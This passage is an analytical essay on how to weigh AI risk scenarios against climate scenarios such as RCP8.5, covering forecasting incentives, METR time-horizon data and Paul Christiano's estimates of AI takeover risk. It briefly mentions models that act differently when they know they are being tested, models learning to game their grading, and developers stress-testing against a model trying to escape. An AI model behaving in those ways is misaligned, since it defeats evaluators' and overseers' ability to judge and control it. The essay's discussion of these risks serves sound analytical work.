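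*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. They range from a plateau, in which AI stays useful but narrow, to an intelligence explosion. The report lists each scenario's assumptions, so a reader can see which ones have failed. The plateau scenario, for example, assumes that AI agents will keep struggling with long tasks and that progress will level off by late 2026.

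Comparing scenarios also shows which events help distinguish between them. In the plateau scenario, coding agents become routine in software teams by mid-2026, much as they do in AI 2027, so their spread is no reason to prefer either scenario. Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is a better test, because it stalls in the plateau scenario but didn't stall in reality. Someone who had read only AI 2027 might have counted both developments as successful predictions.

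A set of scenarios still reflects its authors' choices. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, such as whether AI automates AI research and whether countries sign a safety agreement. Answering yes or no for each gives 512 combinations. The team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. It left out the case where powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a reasonable way to prepare for trouble, but it gives readers a darker set of futures than the full range the team considered possible.

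The team says its scenarios are not predictive, so it doesn't follow that each has a one in five chance. Yet one of its main conclusions is that non-disruptive futures are unlikely and that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". This is a judgment about probability, and the number of scenarios doesn't support it. The project wasn't entirely independent of AI 2027, because the two teams had been in contact and the centre had drawn on Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

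### Who benefits from which scenario

Almost everyone who publishes a scenario has something to gain. An AI company that predicts superintelligence within five years makes itself look like a good investment, and one that predicts the problems will be manageable may avoid regulation. Organizations that work on AI safety get more attention and money when people are frightened. Some critics read AI 2027 as an advertisement for OpenAI, because the leading company in the story resembles OpenAI and absorbs its competitors with the government's help. But Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had left OpenAI and publicly exposed its agreements forbidding former staff to criticize it, which is hard to reconcile with that reading.

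Skeptics also have audiences to keep. In his 2026 essay, Pielke offers paying subscribers his long paper on the misuse of scenarios and urges readers to join before the price goes up. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who criticizes warnings about AI, publishes a newsletter called *AI Panic*. The name would no longer fit if she changed her mind.

Pielke and Ritchie describe a $40 billion "climate intelligence" industry that sells governments and companies predictions, some of them based on RCP8.5. A firm that sells protection against AI attacks benefits from frightening scenarios in a similar way. By contrast, coal and oil companies and politicians who want to repeal climate rules gain if the public concludes from one flawed scenario that climate science is worthless. Pielke expected the fight over RCP8.5 to get more political because it was useful both to people who wanted to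 raise the alarm and to people who wanted to discredit the research.

### Why a motive is a reason to check

Suppose a reader gives some danger a 20 percent chance of being real, and an organization then publishes a report saying it is real. If the organization has no stake in the answer, it might publish such a report 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. The reader should then raise the probability to 67 percent. If the organization depends on donations from worried people, it might publish 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 80 percent when it isn't. The reader should then raise the probability only to 22 percent.

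The motive makes the announcement nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't push the probability below 20 percent, so the funding alone doesn't justify concluding that the danger is imaginary. The calculation covers only the fact that the organization published the report. Any measurements or arguments in the report that other people can check count for as much as they would from anyone else.

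Groups that oppose climate policy, such as the Global Warming Policy Foundation in London, attacked the use of RCP8.5 as business as usual. They were right about the label, though that didn't make them right about climate change. Researchers who ignored them because they had an obvious motive would have kept repeating the mistake.

Motives are still useful for deciding what to check first. Few readers have time to check every number in a long report, so it makes sense to start where the author had both an incentive and a free choice. For AI 2027, that would be how much AI systems speed up AI research, more than the size of a data center. For a reassuring report from an AI company, it might be the assumption that its tests would catch a dangerous model.

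### Four tests

**Did the author choose the scenario before knowing the results?** The designers of the RCPs chose them by their forcing, so everyone knew from the start that one would be extreme. In *Constructing Climate Catastrophism*, Pielke (2025) reports that the 2026 scenarios were chosen in a similar way. A participant told him that the designers had picked warming levels they wanted to include and worked back to the emissions. Pielke thinks this comes very close to assuming the conclusion. The method is sensible for finding out what happens at a given level of warming, but it would assume the conclusion if anyone used the scenarios to show that such warming is likely. *AI 2027* says its assumptions were chosen first, but its second ending was deliberately written to be more hopeful, so the existence of that ending isn't evidence that things could go well.

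None of these scenarios comes with a stated probability. AI 2027 comes closest, since it gives dates for AGI and ranges for some of the steps. Two more sentences could have given the probability that AI would automate its own research by the end of 2027, and the probability of a takeover if it did. If authors refuse to give a probability, they should at least choose a name that doesn't suggest one. Pielke notes that the designers describe High, one of the 2026 climate scenarios, as the result of a "deep political, technological, and structural deviation from current trends", which is hard to mistake for business as usual.

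**Do milder and worse scenarios appear next to it?** AI 2027 has two endings, but both follow from the same rapid progress, so neither shows AI research stalling. AI 2027 offered prizes for alternative scenarios, which helps only if readers also see the winners. The fifth IPCC assessment fails this test if Pielke is right that it no longer included the lower no-policy futures. Worse scenarios matter too, because a company that compares its preferred scenario only with milder ones makes it look like the cautious choice.

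The hardest test to apply is whether an author would accept the same method if it gave the opposite answer, because the answer is usually hypothetical. Kokotajlo's team passes at least partly, since it kept publishing its estimates whether they moved earlier or later. A climate researcher who defends RCP8.5 because past emissions matched it should be willing to drop it when they match RCP4.5 better. Pielke probably fails the test on a minor point. To support his view that one high scenario was implausible, he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and quoted its agreement at length, but he probably would not have counted its opinion as evidence if it had called the scenario plausible.

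## Where the comparison between emissions and AI holds and where it fails

Comparisons between climate warnings and AI warnings are common, but nobody appears to have published a careful one. Most writers use the climate as a precedent to support what they already think about AI. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a polemic against both kinds of warning, complains that climate activists predicted catastrophe by dates that have now passed, and that the same people now warn about AI. It quotes the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and drew the opposite lesson. He said that because people failed to heed the early warnings about the climate, "it would be smart to actually think this one through".

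Whether AI systems will have goals their makers did not intend doesn't depend on which of them is right about the climate. The Dossier's evidence about AI also concerns unemployment, not takeover. It cites research from the Yale Budget Lab that found a largely stable job market, which counts against the claim that AI is already causing mass unemployment but is little evidence about the risk of a takeover.

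*Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist*, a more thoughtful essay from The Breakthrough Institute, never mentions AI. Its author, Ted Nordhaus, co-wrote a 2007 book predicting that continued coal and oil use would make the Amazon collapse and set off wars over food and water. He no longer believes this and explains why step by step. He argues that the emissions behind such predictions were never plausible, that warming is small compared with natural swings in local weather, that damage depends more on how many people and buildings are exposed, and that ice sheets and permafrost would take centuries or longer to melt.

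His case is weakest on the first link. He says the old scenarios combined very high population growth, very high economic growth and slow technological change, a combination that could hardly last. But incomes grow slowly in RCP8.5, and population stays small in SSP5-8.5. He also writes that most worst-case estimates for 2100 are now 3°C or less, whereas the High scenario in the 2026 set is estimated to reach almost 3.5°C. His evidence about damage is better. The death rate from extreme weather has fallen at least 25-fold over the last century or so, despite the warming.

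It would be risky to assume that people can adapt to harm from AI as they do to extreme weather. Storms and floods come every year, so people can learn from one and build better before the next. AI-assisted cyberattacks may also give people that chance, but after a successful AI takeover there might be nobody able to apply the lesson.

### What people can measure

The comparison holds well for the way people use scenarios. In both fields, readers supply their own probability when authors give none, and refuting one pathway does not rule out the others. Those problems would arise with any subject. The two fields differ much more in the evidence for the individual steps.

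Researchers could check RCP8.5 against yearly emissions figures, but nobody publishes a yearly figure for whether AI systems have goals their makers did not intend, and there is no agreed unit for it. The closest AI equivalent to an emissions record is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, up from about an hour in March 2025, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

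That trend has proved robust when checked, but the individual horizon estimates are less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that is only about four months of progress, so the error would matter more for estimates of what AI can do today than for forecasts of when it will reach a given level.

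Equal proportional increases in task length also don't always mean equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

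A larger difference is that researchers can put an emissions figure into a physical model, calculate the warming, and compare such models with the temperature record. Of 17 older projections of global warming, all had the right direction and 10 matched the observed rate. Nobody has an equation that turns a time horizon of 27 hours into a probability that people lose control of AI. That step depends on judgment and on laboratory tests, and some AI models can recognize when they are being tested and may act differently, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring carbon dioxide.

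Outsiders also can't see much of the AI evidence. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers can't check METR's interpretation, whereas anyone can reanalyze the published emissions data, as Hausfather did.

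### Errors in opposite directions

RCP8.5 assumed decades of growth in coal use that didn't happen. In AI, progress has more often been faster than expected. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The best model at the time scored about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026.

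In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year. By February, a new model had reached about 12 hours. Within weeks of making the forecast, Cotra raised it to more than 100 hours in the Planned Obsolescence post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the first forecast than to the correction. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had added harder tasks, companies have stronger unreleased models, and Cotra doubted that anyone would be able to measure horizons over 100 hours. Still, the February result was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and someone who has just been too cautious can easily overcorrect after a single noisy measurement.

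Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated METR's chart to September 1 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours, meaning the length of task that the leading models complete 80 percent of the time. Data from inside OpenAI and Google implied horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Part of this gap may come from the tasks themselves, an objection Naam takes up. If more than one in five of the jobs people give an AI are impossible, no model can complete 80 percent of them.

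We therefore shouldn't assume that AI forecasts are too high because of what happened to RCP8.5, or too low because of FrontierMath. In both cases, though, there is a danger of extending a recent trend too far. RCP8.5 was designed after a decade of rapid growth. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to about 2,700 hours in two years, or 16 months of full-time work. If the doubling time slowed to seven months, they would reach about 290 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work.

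### What fast progress shows about the later stages

Suppose the first stage of a threat model is that a company builds highly capable AI by a certain date. Someone gives this stage a 40 percent chance and all the later stages together a 10 percent chance if the first happens, so the total is 4 percent. AI then improves so quickly that the first stage looks 95 percent likely. The total rises to 9.5 percent, but further progress can't raise it above 10 percent unless the later stages also become more likely.

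The FrontierMath result, like AI 2027's successful predictions about coding, is evidence for the first stage but not for later ones, such as the system having unintended goals. Someone can therefore be right about the speed of AI progress and still greatly overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

The speed of AI progress may still affect the later stages indirectly. If highly capable AI arrives in two years instead of twenty, researchers have less time to learn how to control it, and the 10 percent may need to rise. But AI might also do much of the safety research, which would be a reason to lower the 10 percent. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a high score in mathematics is compatible with both.

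### Two readings of the same evidence

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip".

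In a podcast interview the following week (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also gave superintelligence maybe a one in three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and to METR's finding about Anthropic.

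In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They also expect people and organizations to change slowly, which will limit how quickly AI transforms society, however capable it becomes.

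METR's November report contains evidence for both sides. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential gains in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

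People or computers can check mathematical results, so these results support Christiano's timeline only if the same abilities carry over to work that is harder to check. The rejected papers support Kapoor and colleagues only for now, since a 5 percent score on FrontierMath Tier 4 also looked like a clear limit in July 2025. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests on better models, which should show whether the gap is closing.

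They may also disagree about whether slow adoption by institutions would protect people. A hospital that takes years to adopt a new AI system delays both the system's benefits and its accidents. Christiano thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data center could be too capable for people to compete with or control. If so, a takeover wouldn't have to wait for hospitals, factories or government offices to adopt AI. But slow adoption would be a serious obstacle if a takeover required AI to be running those places already.

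Christiano's numbers imply a high probability for this later step. He says the risk of a takeover within a year would be "significantly more than" 10 percent if developers went at full speed. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving in that time, he must put the chance that it would lead to a takeover within the year above 30 percent. The mathematical results support the one in three estimate but not the 30 percent, for which he has other reasons. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of actual help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

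Kapoor and colleagues summarize their position in four theses, none of which includes a probability of takeover. They call for a broad set of defenses and consider society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected one. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. A government could pursue both policies, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that slowing down can gain valuable time.

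### When a warning changes the outcome

Christiano told his audience in Toronto that he hoped the real risk was lower than 50%, because he hoped governments would slow AI development. If they did and nothing terrible happened, many people would conclude that he had been wrong.

Suppose a warning has a 50 percent chance of being right, and people respond with precautions that prevent 80 percent of real disasters. In 100 such cases, the danger is real in 50, and the precautions prevent 40 of those disasters, so 90 cases end without one. The danger was real in 40 of those 90 cases, or 44 percent, so the absence of a disaster should lower confidence in the warning only from 50 to 44 percent. If people had ignored the warning and nothing had happened, they could have concluded that it was wrong.

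The Dossier complains that alarmists can't lose, because they count a disaster as proof that they were right and the lack of one as proof that people acted in time. It is right to reject the second claim. In the example, the lack of a disaster is slightly less likely if the warning was right, so it can't support the warning, but it is only very weak evidence against it.

Low probabilities are even harder to test. If one forecaster puts the chance of an AI takeover next year at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent, a reader who finds them equally credible should lower their confidence in the first forecaster only from 50 to about 48 percent after a year without a takeover.

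When people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, checking earlier events can help them judge the warning. A family that leaves two hours early because the highway may close, and catches its flight, can still find out whether the highway closed. Someone who warns about AI can make the warning easier to judge by saying what they expect to happen before any catastrophe, for example that tests will catch systems concealing their goals. They should also say what they expect if nobody takes precautions, separately from their overall forecast, as Christiano partly did.

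Even good records may not settle who deserves credit. Researchers have yearly emissions figures but still disagree about whether people's efforts made RCP8.5 implausible. Nordhaus rejects the idea that climate policy explains the lower estimates of warming.

Warnings can also help cause what they predict. The Dossier suggests that companies are hiring fewer junior workers because politicians have convinced them that AI will replace those workers. It cites a poll showing that people fear job losses and a bank's description of employers using AI to avoid adding staff. We would see much the same evidence if AI really were doing some of the work. Warnings about more serious dangers could have a similar effect, since a government that believes superintelligence is near might hurry to build it first.

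### Stress tests and small risks

A worst-case scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. Bank supervisors test whether a bank would survive a deep recession, but they don't claim that one is coming, and a bank that fails the test isn't necessarily about to collapse. AI developers can likewise assume that a model is trying to escape and check whether their security would hold. The technical uses of RCP8.5 are legitimate for the same reason.

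A stress test can reveal a weakness, but deciding how much to spend on fixing it requires an estimate of how likely the disaster is. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a $300 million precaution would halve its chance of happening. If that chance is 1 percent, the precaution prevents $500 million of losses on average and is worth buying. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it prevents only $50 million, which is less than it costs.

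Nordhaus distrusts policies based on tail risks, which are unlikely but very damaging outcomes. He objects that advocates of these policies demand strong action now against dangers nobody can quantify or disprove, and then put these improbable dangers at the center of the debate. He criticizes Varun Sivaram, who runs a climate project at the Council on Foreign Relations, for describing risks above 5 percent as tail risks, which are below 5 percent by definition. Nordhaus may be right about the term, but a risk above 5 percent deserves more attention than a tail risk.

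He makes a better point about the size of the harm. He argues that a collapse of the Atlantic current that warms western Europe would not freeze the whole continent. If he is right, a 1 percent chance of such a collapse is not a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. AI risks need the same check, because an AI could escape from a company's computers without causing human extinction.

Precautions can create risks of their own. Christiano worries that if companies slowed down later, while their security was still as weak as it is now, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. A pause that removed a 1 percent risk of takeover but added a 1 percent risk of something equally bad would leave the total risk about the same.

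A 1 percent risk is a good reason to act when evidence supports the figure and the precaution would do more good than harm. The case is stronger if the damage would be permanent, because people couldn't correct their mistake after the first disaster. If the figure is only a guess, paying for better evidence may be the best first step, if there is time to collect it.

The current dispute is often about much larger probabilities. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20 percent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a plan either way. Neither number is a probability of catastrophe, but if such an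 explosion had even a 5 percent chance of ending in one, Erdil's 20 percent would make the overall risk 1 percent.
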